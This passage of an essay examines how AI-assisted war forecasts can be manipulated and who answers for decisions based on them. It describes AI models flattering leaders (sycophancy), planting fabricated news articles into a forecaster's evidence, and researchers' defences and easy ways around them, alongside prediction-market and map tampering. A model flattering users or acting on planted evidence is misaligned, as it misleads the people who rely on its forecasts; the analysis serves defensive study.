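Manipulators can also target betting markets, because some forecasting systems rely heavily on market prices. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how long the effects of price manipulation last. For each of 817 markets on the website Manifold, they chose at random whether to bet enough to raise the price by five percentage points, bet enough to lower it by five, or do nothing. Other traders partly corrected the prices, but the effects were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders were harder to move, as were those with a matching market on another site.

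Manifold's traders in that experiment played mainly for reputation and donations to charity, although a second experiment with a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results. A five-point push is also small, and would matter to the leader only if the forecast was already close to the threshold for attacking, such as 52%.

A manipulator can instead change the record that decides who wins the bet. In November 2025, users of Polymarket, a large betting site, could bet on whether Russia would capture an intersection in the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the 15th. The rules, which appear in Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15?*, relied on a map by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. If the map showed any part of the intersection in red by the deadline, "yes" would win, even if Russia later lost the intersection.

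Someone with access to the map then added a Russian advance that had not happened. Polymarket paid out, and the advance disappeared from the map. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that users had bet $1.3 million on the market and some long-shot bets stood to earn profits of up to 33,000%. Matthew Gault, who reported the story for 404 Media, put the total at $1.8 million in Texas Public Radio's *On online prediction markets, people place bets* (2025), and said nobody had disputed the result in time to stop the payment.

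In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the institute apologised for an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" but did not mention betting. It dated the edit to the night of 15–16 November in Washington, while 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* gave the morning of the 15th. Responsible Statecraft found that the institute had removed a researcher's name from its website on 18 November, and an unnamed source said the institute had fired the researcher. None of these reports proves that whoever made the edit was trying to win a bet.

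Whatever the motive, the edit would have misled any system that used the market's result to learn or to measure its own accuracy. A forecaster that had correctly given Russia a 1% chance would have received a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible.

Gamblers have also tried to change news reports. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Beit Shemesh. According to *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026), people had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and an intercepted missile would not count under the rules. Strangers pressed Fabian to say that Israel had intercepted the missile, circulated a fake email in which he agreed, and threatened him and his family. He refused to change the story. The Washington Post reviewed one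 of the threats (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The people threatening Fabian didn't need to care who won the war, so a ministry looking only for enemy deception could overlook them.

If the ministry ignored betting markets altogether, it could miss real secrets reflected in their prices. CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026) describes a group of accounts that won 98% of their bets. A sudden price change might therefore come from a manipulator or from an official who knows the plan. The ministry could run its forecast with and without market prices, and investigate if the results are far apart.

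### How much to discount a suspicious sign

A leader who suspects deception can calculate how much the evidence should still count. Suppose victory and defeat are equally likely, and then a sign of defeat appears, such as reports that the neighbour has doubled its garrison. In the past, this sign has appeared in 90% of lost wars and 10% of won ones. If it is genuine, the chance of defeat rises from 50% to 90%.

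Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the neighbour can fake the sign at will, in which case the leader would see it whoever was going to win. The sign then appears in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 93% of lost wars and 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 37% of won ones. The chance of defeat is:

0.93 / (0.93 + 0.37) ≈ 72%

The leader's chance of victory is then 28%, still well below the 50% needed to prefer an attack to the settlement worth 30. A higher chance that the neighbour can fake the sign would weaken it further, but even certainty would only return the leader's chance of victory to 50%.

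Some leaders go further and treat a sign of defeat as proof that the neighbour is weak and bluffing. This can be correct if the neighbour fakes the sign only when it would lose a war. But the sign makes victory more likely than not only if the chance that a weak neighbour would fake it is above 89%, which is far more than a vague suspicion can support.

More signs help less than one might expect if the same enemy could fake all of them.

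| Signs, all pointing to defeat | Chance of defeat if none can be fake | Chance of defeat with a 30% chance that the enemy can fake them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 72% |
| 2 | 99% | 74% |
| 5 | Over 99% | 70% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 64% |

The figures in the last column eventually fall because genuine signs seldom all agree. Even in a war the leader will lose, ten independent signs would all point to defeat only about 35% of the time. Complete agreement therefore makes it more likely that one party controls all ten, as British intelligence controlled Germany's agents in 1944. If the enemy had to fake each sign separately, with a 30% chance of being able to fake each one, two signs pointing to defeat would mean an 86% chance of defeat instead of 74%.

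The 30% is a judgement, and it should be lower for signs that are hard to fake. Anyone can publish a false article about a new armoured division, but faking the evidence that satellites, radio listeners and local farmers would pick up over a month takes much more work.

### Distortion from inside

The leader's own staff can distort a forecast without touching the software by inflating the figures it uses. In the earlier combat model, the attack succeeded only if the attackers were at least 64% as effective as the defenders. Suppose the real figure is 55%, but four levels of command each add three percentage points to avoid disappointing their superiors. The ministry's system receives 67% and predicts victory, when the real figure would have led it to predict defeat.

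The most famous example comes from Japan's preparations for the battle of Midway. In May 1942 the navy rehearsed the operation in a war game. According to Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, two officers who later wrote a history of the battle, an umpire ruled that American bombers had scored nine hits and sunk two carriers, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was running the game, reduced the nine hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*. He later allowed the sunken *Kaga* to take part in the next stage. The Americans sank both ships in the actual battle a month later.

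Ugaki's ruling was easier to defend than the story suggests. The bombers in the game came from land bases, and in the real battle the aircraft based on Midway hit none of the Japanese carriers. Planes from American carriers sank them. Bringing back the *Kaga* could also have been a practical way to rehearse the later operations. Historians are also cautious about Fuchida's story because they have found other parts of his account of Midway to be false. But Ugaki was chief of staff to the admiral whose plan the game was testing, so he was a poor choice to decide which losses counted.

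This kind of distortion also happens in democracies, though outsiders there have a better chance of exposing it. In 1967 the American command in Vietnam resisted counting local militias in its estimate of enemy strength, which kept the total below 300,000. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, thought the real number was closer to 600,000. The lower figure went into the official estimate that November, about two months before the enemy launched the Tet Offensive across South Vietnam.

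*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace 2022) argues that autocrats are especially exposed to manipulated forecasts, because their officials have more reason to hide bad news and the press and the opposition have less freedom to reveal it. An AI system trained on these officials' figures may repeat the ruler's prejudices as statistics. The paper gives the example of Wuhan in early 2020, where the local government kept reporting no new cases of COVID-19 until important political meetings had ended. It also suggests that Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine because he misjudged Ukrainian morale and his own army.

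*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago, models a dictator whose repression makes losing power more dangerous for him. The dictator therefore values loyalty in subordinates more than competence, and less competent subordinates make bad decisions more likely. Better forecasting software would not solve this problem if the dictator also chose its operators for their loyalty.

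A year after his article with Newman and Wallace, Farrell (2023) described its bold arguments as "plausibility claims" in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, but pointed to new evidence from Eddie Yang, a doctoral student. Yang studied 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, using a real company's model for spotting politically sensitive text. The model performed poorly because people censor themselves, and adding more Weibo posts hardly helped. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users could write more freely, improved it significantly. Yang was studying censorship rather than war, but an army that wants to know its readiness might similarly learn more from a few outside inspections than from another thousand reports by its own officers.

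The model may also flatter the leader. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model agree with users too readily. In *Sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, Marcus discusses a Princeton study which found that flattering chatbots make people more certain than they should be, and wonders whether the danger extends to decisions about war. Leaders make this problem more likely when they ask leading questions, such as "We have a 70% chance of winning, don't we?"

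The ministry can test for flattery by hiding who is asking. If the system gives the leader's army a 20% chance of taking the province when asked neutrally but 35% when told that the leader hopes to attack, flattery may account for the extra 15 points. Analysts could also pose as the neighbour's staff, ask how likely the neighbour is to keep the province, and check that this chance and the leader's chance of taking it add up to 100%.

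### Defences and what they cost

Buying several models gives limited protection against manipulation, because models that read the same news can all make the same mistake. On Zhang and Stadie's prediction-market questions, the false article reversed 73% to 77% of opposing forecasts in each of four models from different companies. A second model adds more protection if it uses different evidence, such as satellite images instead of press reports.

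A sensitivity test can show which evidence to check. The ministry removes one source at a time and reruns the forecast. If removing one report about the garrison raises the forecast chance of victory from 20% to 45%, an intelligence officer should find out who wrote it. The test works less well if the enemy has planted the same claim in several places, so the ministry should also remove groups of related sources together.

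A red team, a group whose job is to think like the enemy, can look for those connections. It could ask how the neighbour would deliberately produce this forecast, then search for signs that it had done so. The team needs to report to someone other than the officers who wrote the plan. Otherwise those officers could overrule its findings, as happened with the hits on the *Akagi*.

Zhang and Stadie tested two defences against fabricated news. In the first, models judged whether each passage was fabricated. This removed almost every invented article, but also about a third of the genuine passages, because a model can't confirm an event that happened after its training. The second divided the archive into eight parts, made a separate forecast from each and took the median, so that one false article could affect only one forecast. Each defence stopped a single false article, but the researchers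 found easy ways around both. Together, the defences stopped four planted articles but not sixteen altered copies of real ones. The combination also discarded 39% of the genuine news and changed 29% of the decisions when there was no attack. It requires control of the news archive, which systems that search the open web don't have.

A forecasting system may detect a problem without correcting its forecast. The AIA Forecaster has a supervisor, a model that reviews the other agents' forecasts. In 29% of the runs with a false article, the supervisor flagged that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But it could replace the agents' average forecast only when its confidence was high, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs. A ministry could instead send every such warning to a human analyst before the leader sees the forecast.

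*Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026) recommends that commanders stress-test predictive systems and set strict confidence thresholds before a crisis starts. But a threshold can give an adversary a new target. If a forecast below a 30% chance of success automatically delays an attack by two weeks, a neighbour that needs two weeks to bring up reinforcements only has to push the forecast from 31% to 29%. The government could make this harder by keeping the exact threshold secret, or by ordering a review whenever the forecast moves suddenly.

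Every defence against manipulation also gives leaders a respectable reason to reject forecasts they dislike. Suppose the odds of victory are even, and then one sign points to victory and another to defeat, each nine times as likely under the outcome it indicates. The two signs should cancel out. But if the leader applies the 30% chance of fakery only to the bad sign, the chance of victory comes out at 78%, and the leader attacks. Applying it to both signs would bring the estimate back to 50%. A government should therefore decide which sources it distrusts before it knows what they report, and check good news as carefully as bad.

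Joseph Stalin had good reasons to distrust warnings of a German invasion in 1941. Britain was fighting Germany almost alone and had much to gain from drawing the Soviet Union into the war, so British warnings could have been a trick. Germany was also spreading false explanations for its troops in the east. In June, less than a week before Germany invaded, Soviet intelligence passed on a warning from a source inside the German air force headquarters, and Stalin wrote on the report that the man was a "disinformer".

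## Who answers for a decision that followed or overrode a forecast

Stalin wrote an insult on the warning from the German air force headquarters, so historians know he saw it. No Soviet court, parliament or newspaper could ask him why he ignored it. In a country where these institutions can question a leader, one who follows or overrides a forecast may have to answer for the decision morally, legally and politically. Leaders are morally responsible if people can fairly blame them, legally responsible if a court can penalize them, and politically responsible if voters or a legislature can remove them from office.

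A leader can accept responsibility for a failure without losing anything. After the Bay of Pigs invasion failed in 1961, Kennedy told reporters that he was "the responsible officer of the Government", and his approval rating rose to 83%. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, left his job that November.

The UN Charter forbids states to settle territorial disputes by force, so the leader's attack in May would probably be illegal whether the forecast chance of victory was 20% or 90%. Since 2018 the International Criminal Court has been able to try leaders for the crime of aggression, but it can't try nationals of states that haven't joined the court, such as the United States, Russia and China, unless the UN Security Council refers the case.

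A mistaken forecast matters more when a state claims self-defence. Suppose a system wrongly predicts that a neighbour is about to invade, and the leader strikes first. In one of the policy briefs that Erskine collected, the lawyer Ashley Deeks argues that the strike would probably break international law unless the state had made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake. A government that had never protected its system against hacking or planted data would struggle to show that it had made such a mistake.

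A state can owe compensation even if no official committed a crime. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) argues that military AI raises no unique problem for state responsibility, though it may make it harder to hold individuals responsible.

### Whether deference leaves nobody to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that keep learning can create a "responsibility gap". People usually blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could have predicted and controlled it. The makers and users of a learning machine may be unable to do either, in which case nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm it causes. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. He thought it unfair to blame the programmers or the commander for choices they couldn't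 control, and pointless to punish a machine that can't suffer. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths.

The disputed province could produce such a gap. Leaving aside the legality of the attack, suppose the leader defers to the 20% forecast and takes the settlement worth 30. Years later, analysts discover that the system had learned a misleading pattern from past mountain wars, and that the right figure was 70%. Attacking would have been worth 50 on average, so the error lost the country 20. The developers didn't know about the pattern, the leader couldn't have seen it, and nobody can put the software on trial.

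Erskine argues that political and military leaders, and the executive and legislative bodies involved, remain responsible for decisions to use force, and that advice from a machine does not shift or reduce that responsibility. Erskine worries that leaders will believe it does. Erskine and Miller expect this belief to become more tempting as language models sound more human, because people may treat a model's answer as the considered judgement of someone who could share the blame. Automation bias would add to the temptation.

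The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a leader can be answerable for a decision without being guilty of anything. The leader chose to rely on the system and can be asked why. A leader who can show that the system had done well on comparable questions, and that the ministry had checked its inputs, deserves little blame for the hidden error, but one who never asked about either has a bad answer. Sparrow's argument is also weaker for a forecast than for a weapon, since the leader has months to question the 20% estimate before acting on it. There may still be cases where everyone behaved reasonably and the country lost out anyway, but that can happen with human advisers too.

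A leader can also be morally guilty for refusing to use a machine. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that a commander who knowingly chooses a slower or less discriminating human process over a more precise AI system may also have "dirty hands", meaning moral guilt that remains even after a defensible choice. Filler is writing about the use of lethal force, but the argument extends to a leader who ignores a better forecast and sends soldiers into a war they will probably lose. The argument depends on the system being better than human judgment, which nobody has yet shown for predictions of who will win a war.

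### Officials who could take responsibility for a forecast

In *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, Mitja Sienknecht proposes closing the gap in responsibility by deciding in advance who will take responsibility for an AI system. Proxy responsibility means that one actor takes responsibility for the decisions of another that can't bear it. So many people contribute to an AI system that no single person is obviously to blame for its output, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Sienknecht would therefore set up an AI oversight body through which individuals could take on this responsibility. In the brief for Erskine's collection, the body is a government department that advises on decisions to use force and includes developers, decision-makers, and experts in law, ethics and technology.

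For the province, such a body would have to state whether the system was fit to forecast this war. If it approved the system without testing it on any wars, its members should answer for the mountain error. The leader should answer for it if the body warned that the system was untested and the leader relied on the 20% anyway. The proposal works less well if the body approves the system as a group and no individual signs the approval. Slaw's *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility* (2026), which discusses AI committees in ordinary organisations, observes that committees deliberate and recommend but are seldom designed to be responsible for a risk, and that their members usually have other full-time duties. Because the body would include developers and decision-makers, some members would also be judging their own work. It would be easier to hold responsible a single named official who could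 refuse approval and was protected from dismissal for doing so.

The error could also have come, unnoticed, from the integrators, the engineers, lawyers and project managers who fit an AI system into an organisation. They connect it to the ministry's data, explain its limits to users and tell developers what the users need. According to Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) in an early draft of *Integrators at War*, people commonly blame an AI system's failure on its design or its users and overlook the integrators. The published version, *Integrators at war* (2026), gives the example of senior American officials who discussed an imminent attack on Yemen in 2025 over Signal, a commercial messaging app. One of them had accidentally added a journalist, whose number his phone had saved under another person's name. The encryption worked, but nobody whose job was to make the app safe for this purpose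 had been involved.

Integrators may see a problem and be unable to fix it. Müller and colleagues point out that they often rank far below the politicians and generals who use the system, who can overrule them or dismiss them if they are outside consultants. Some will therefore keep quiet. Who deserves the blame for a wrong 20% depends on how it came about:

| Cause of the wrong forecast | Who should answer for it |
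|---|---|
| The model misread mountain wars, and nobody tested it on wars | The official who approved it |
| An integrator connected an outdated list of the army's ammunition | The integrator, if they had the time and authority to check |
| The integrator reported the outdated list, and the leader's office ignored the report | The leader's office |
| The model had a flaw that reasonable tests would have missed | The leader must explain the decision, but may deserve no blame |

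Telling these cases apart years later would require a record of what went into the system, who had checked it and what warnings they gave. Müller and colleagues recommend thorough logs of inputs and outputs for this kind of system. They add that AI is harder to integrate into decisions about war than encryption, because an army learns that its encryption has failed when the enemy acts on intercepted messages, but nobody can observe a war that a government decided not to fight.

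### The double black box

Even a complete record doesn't help a legislature that can't see it. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks describes two obstacles to overseeing a government's use of AI in national security. The first black box is government secrecy. The government classifies much of what it does, so outsiders don't know what it decided or why. The second, inside the first, is an AI model whose reasoning even the officials using it may not understand. A legislator who asked why the leader had accepted the settlement might be told that the forecast was secret. Even with clearance to see it, the legislator might not find anyone who could explain it.

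US Senator Jay Rockefeller had a similar experience that didn't involve AI. In 2003, when he was the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, the government told him about a secret surveillance programme but barred him from discussing it with his staff. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't evaluate the programme, and he kept a sealed copy of the letter. The copy later proved that he had objected, but his objection didn't stop the programme.

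Courts are even less likely to intervene. In a lecture that Handrinos (2026) reports in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, Deeks noted that courts have to wait for someone to bring a case and usually defer to the government on national security. In 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected a claim by the mothers of two soldiers killed in Iraq, who wanted an inquiry into the legality of the war.

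Legislatures have more power, especially before the fighting starts. In Germany the government generally needs parliament's consent to send troops into combat. In Britain, David Cameron abandoned strikes on Syria in 2013 after the House of Commons voted against them by 285 to 272, though no law required him to. Theresa May ordered strikes there in 2018 without asking for a vote first. A legislature that must approve or fund a war can refuse to do so until it has seen the forecast.

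Deeks suggests that the US Congress set up a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff, who could have given Rockefeller the help he lacked. Deeks would also like a law for high-risk uses of AI modelled on the one for covert action, which requires the president to approve each operation in writing and inform Congress. It could require the president to sign off on these uses personally. An ally that shares intelligence or bases can also ask how a forecast was made before joining a war. Deeks is sceptical of international agreements to limit high-risk uses of AI, since they would be hard to enforce.

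The second black box, the model itself, may matter less than the first. Osonde Osoba argues in another brief in Erskine's collection that technical explanations of opaque models won't solve the problem of accountability. A committee can question a minister about a model without understanding how it works inside, just as it can question a minister about a general's advice without knowing what happens in the general's brain. It can ask what question the ministry put to the system, how well the system had done on similar questions, and how much the 20% forecast changed when the ministry changed the figures for the garrison.

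### What one victory or defeat proves

Suppose the leader estimates a 70% chance of victory, overrides the machine's forecast of 20%, attacks and wins. The victory favours the leader's estimate by only 0.7/0.2, or 3.5 to 1, but the public will probably conclude that the leader was right and the machine wrong. A defeat would favour the machine's estimate by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7 to 1.

How much this should change anyone's mind depends on what they thought before the war. If one of the two estimates must be right, the chance that it was the leader's changes as follows:

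| Chance the leader's estimate was right, before the war | After a victory | After a defeat |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | 9% |
| 50% | 78% | 27% |
| 80% | 93% | 60% |

Even after a victory, an investigator who had good reason to trust the machine should still think it was slightly more likely than the leader to have been right. Likewise, a defeat should not stop an investigator from trusting the leader if there was good reason to do so before the war. It would take defeats in three separate wars to favour the machine by about 19 to 1, and few leaders stay in office long enough to lose three wars.

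Punishing leaders because they lost therefore punishes some who made good decisions, and it would also change what leaders decide. Suppose a law sends leaders to prison if they override a forecast of defeat and then lose. For the leader personally, victory is worth 20, prison −60 and the settlement 0. The leader will attack only if the chance of victory is above 75%, although the country does better by attacking at anything above 50%. A leader with excellent evidence for a 70% chance of victory would take the settlement, leaving the country worse off by 20 on average than if it had attacked. Officials call this defensive decision-making, because it protects the decision-maker rather than the people affected.

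Some of this caution may be welcome, since leaders who start wars are often overconfident. But the same law would give a losing leader another reason to gamble for resurrection by taking greater risks in the hope of avoiding defeat. It would also unfairly favor leaders who follow the forecast and settle, because no one can find out whether an attack would have worked.

Voters can remove a leader for any reason, and may be right to do so over a lost war when they have little else to judge by. Criminal penalties should depend on conduct that investigators can prove without knowing who won, such as hiding a forecast from the legislature, destroying records or ordering analysts to change a number, and should apply equally to leaders who win and leaders who lose.

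### What the Iraq Inquiry could establish

Judging a decision by its process requires evidence of what the leader knew at the time. The fullest public example of gathering such evidence is the British inquiry into the Iraq War, which John Chilcot, a retired civil servant, led from 2009 to 2016. The inquiry read government documents, questioned witnesses, and published a report of about 2.6 million words. It concluded that Britain had joined the 2003 invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, and that ministers had presented the threat from Iraq's supposed weapons "with a certainty that was not justified".

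The inquiry could check the memories of the people involved against the records. Tony Blair, the prime minister in 2003, told it that nobody could have known in advance how difficult Iraq would be after the invasion. The inquiry answered, "We do not agree that hindsight is required." Officials had warned beforehand about fighting among Iraqis, Iranian interference and al-Qaeda activity in Iraq. The inquiry also published Blair's notes to President George W. Bush, including one that began "I will be with you, whatever" and was dated July 2002, eight months before the invasion.

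The inquiry could say much less where the record was thin. Shortly before the invasion, the attorney general advised that it would be legal only if Iraq had committed further breaches of its UN obligations. Blair's office confirmed in writing that it was "unequivocally the Prime Minister's view" that Iraq had done so. The confirmation showed who was responsible for that judgement but gave no reasons for it, and the inquiry couldn't determine what evidence Blair had relied on.

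The warnings about the aftermath were mostly in words rather than numbers, so the inquiry also couldn't tell how likely officials had thought each danger was. If the files had contained a February 2003 forecast of, say, a 60% chance of widespread fighting between Iraqis by 2005, the inquiry could have asked Blair whether he had seen it and, if so, whether he had disbelieved it or accepted the risk.

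The inquiry had no power to punish anyone, and Blair had left office two years before it began. In 2017 the High Court blocked an attempt to prosecute him for aggression, because that isn't a crime in English law. A record can establish moral responsibility long after a leader has escaped political and legal responsibility. Deeks recommends that governments commit to holding open reviews of AI errors, modelled on those some armed forces carry out after killing civilians. Such reviews could begin within weeks.

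### Rules for recording and disclosure

The simplest rule would require the ministry to log each forecast before the leader decides. The log would include the exact question, the model version, the information it used and every run. Otherwise, officials could keep asking until they got the answer they wanted. If each run independently has a 10% chance of putting the probability of victory above 50%, there is an 88% chance that at least one of twenty runs will.

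Spies could also steal the log, and a leaked forecast of defeat can frighten soldiers and allies. The ministry can reduce this risk by keeping the log offline and publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code calculated from the text. Changing even one figure would produce a different code, so an inquiry could later check that nobody had altered the log. The ministry should first add a long random string to each entry, because an enemy could otherwise try likely entries until one matched the code. Some officials may respond by not asking the system at all, so the government should require at least one forecast before any planned offensive, so that a missing entry would itself be evidence.

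Requiring a signed reason for an override has a precedent in British spending rules. If a department's most senior civil servant thinks a minister's plan is poor value for money, the minister can go ahead only by signing a written direction, which auditors and usually parliament will see. In 2015 two ministers used this procedure to give £3 million to the charity Kids Company against official advice. When the charity collapsed within weeks, a parliamentary committee could immediately question the people who made the decision.

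Leaders might start following bad forecasts just to avoid signing anything. The remedy is to require a signed reason whether they follow or override the forecast, so that a leader who accepts the 20% also has to explain why it is credible. Lawyers might still fill the form with empty phrases, as in the letter from Blair's office. A useful reason would name a fact the system lacks, such as the garrison commander's secret offer, and state how much it changes the estimate. Investigators should treat an honest reason that turned out to be wrong more leniently than a missing one, or leaders will write as little as possible.

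The timing of the signature matters too. In December 1985 Ronald Reagan signed a document approving CIA help with an arms shipment to Iran from the month before. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, destroyed the document a year later as the scandal broke. Congress has since banned retroactive approvals of covert action, but in an emergency the president may put the approval in writing up to 48 hours after the decision if someone records the decision when it is made. The same exception would suit a leader who has to respond to an attack within minutes.

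Disclosure to a legislative committee is the most dangerous of these rules while negotiations continue. If the neighbour learned that the leader would act on a forecast of 20%, it could cut its offer from 30 to 1. Suppose each person who sees the forecast has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. Telling twenty people would mean an 18% chance of a leak and an expected loss of about 5, while telling eight would mean an 8% chance and a loss of about 2. American presidents can already limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight members of Congress.

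A small group is easier for the government to mislead, and its members can do little if they have to keep silent. They should therefore have at least one cleared expert to help them and the right to put written objections in the log. The whole committee could see the forecast once the settlement is signed or the attack has begun. After an attack, the committee could no longer prevent the war, but it could still decide whether to keep funding it. A legislature that has to authorise an attack in advance needs the forecast before it votes, and should accept the greater risk of leaks.

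Finally, the government could require a second forecast from a team that hasn't seen the first. That team should have its own sources and report to a different minister. In another of the briefs, Yee-Kuang Heng recommends that Australia build a similar "challenge function" into its defence assessments to question AI-assisted intelligence.

Waiting for a second forecast could take too long. Osoba describes a hypothetical case in which slow procedures for using AI responsibly weaken deterrence, because an enemy knows that the state will need more time to respond. Delay does less harm when the state is planning an attack. Suppose waiting two weeks for the second forecast lowers the chance of victory from 70% to 65%. If the attack is a good idea, the delay reduces its expected value by 5. If the real chance of victory is only 20%, cancelling the attack and accepting the settlement raises the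 expected value by 30. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it has more than about a 14% chance of stopping a mistaken attack. A team that starts work when planning begins may cause no delay.

The greater danger is that the leader will ignore the second forecast. After failing to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence created a unit to argue against its prevailing view. In the weeks before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, the head of that unit reportedly warned several times that a conflict might be near, but senior officers didn't change their assessment. If the second team puts the chance of taking the province at 25% and the leader still believes it is 70%, the leader should have to address both forecasts in the signed reason.
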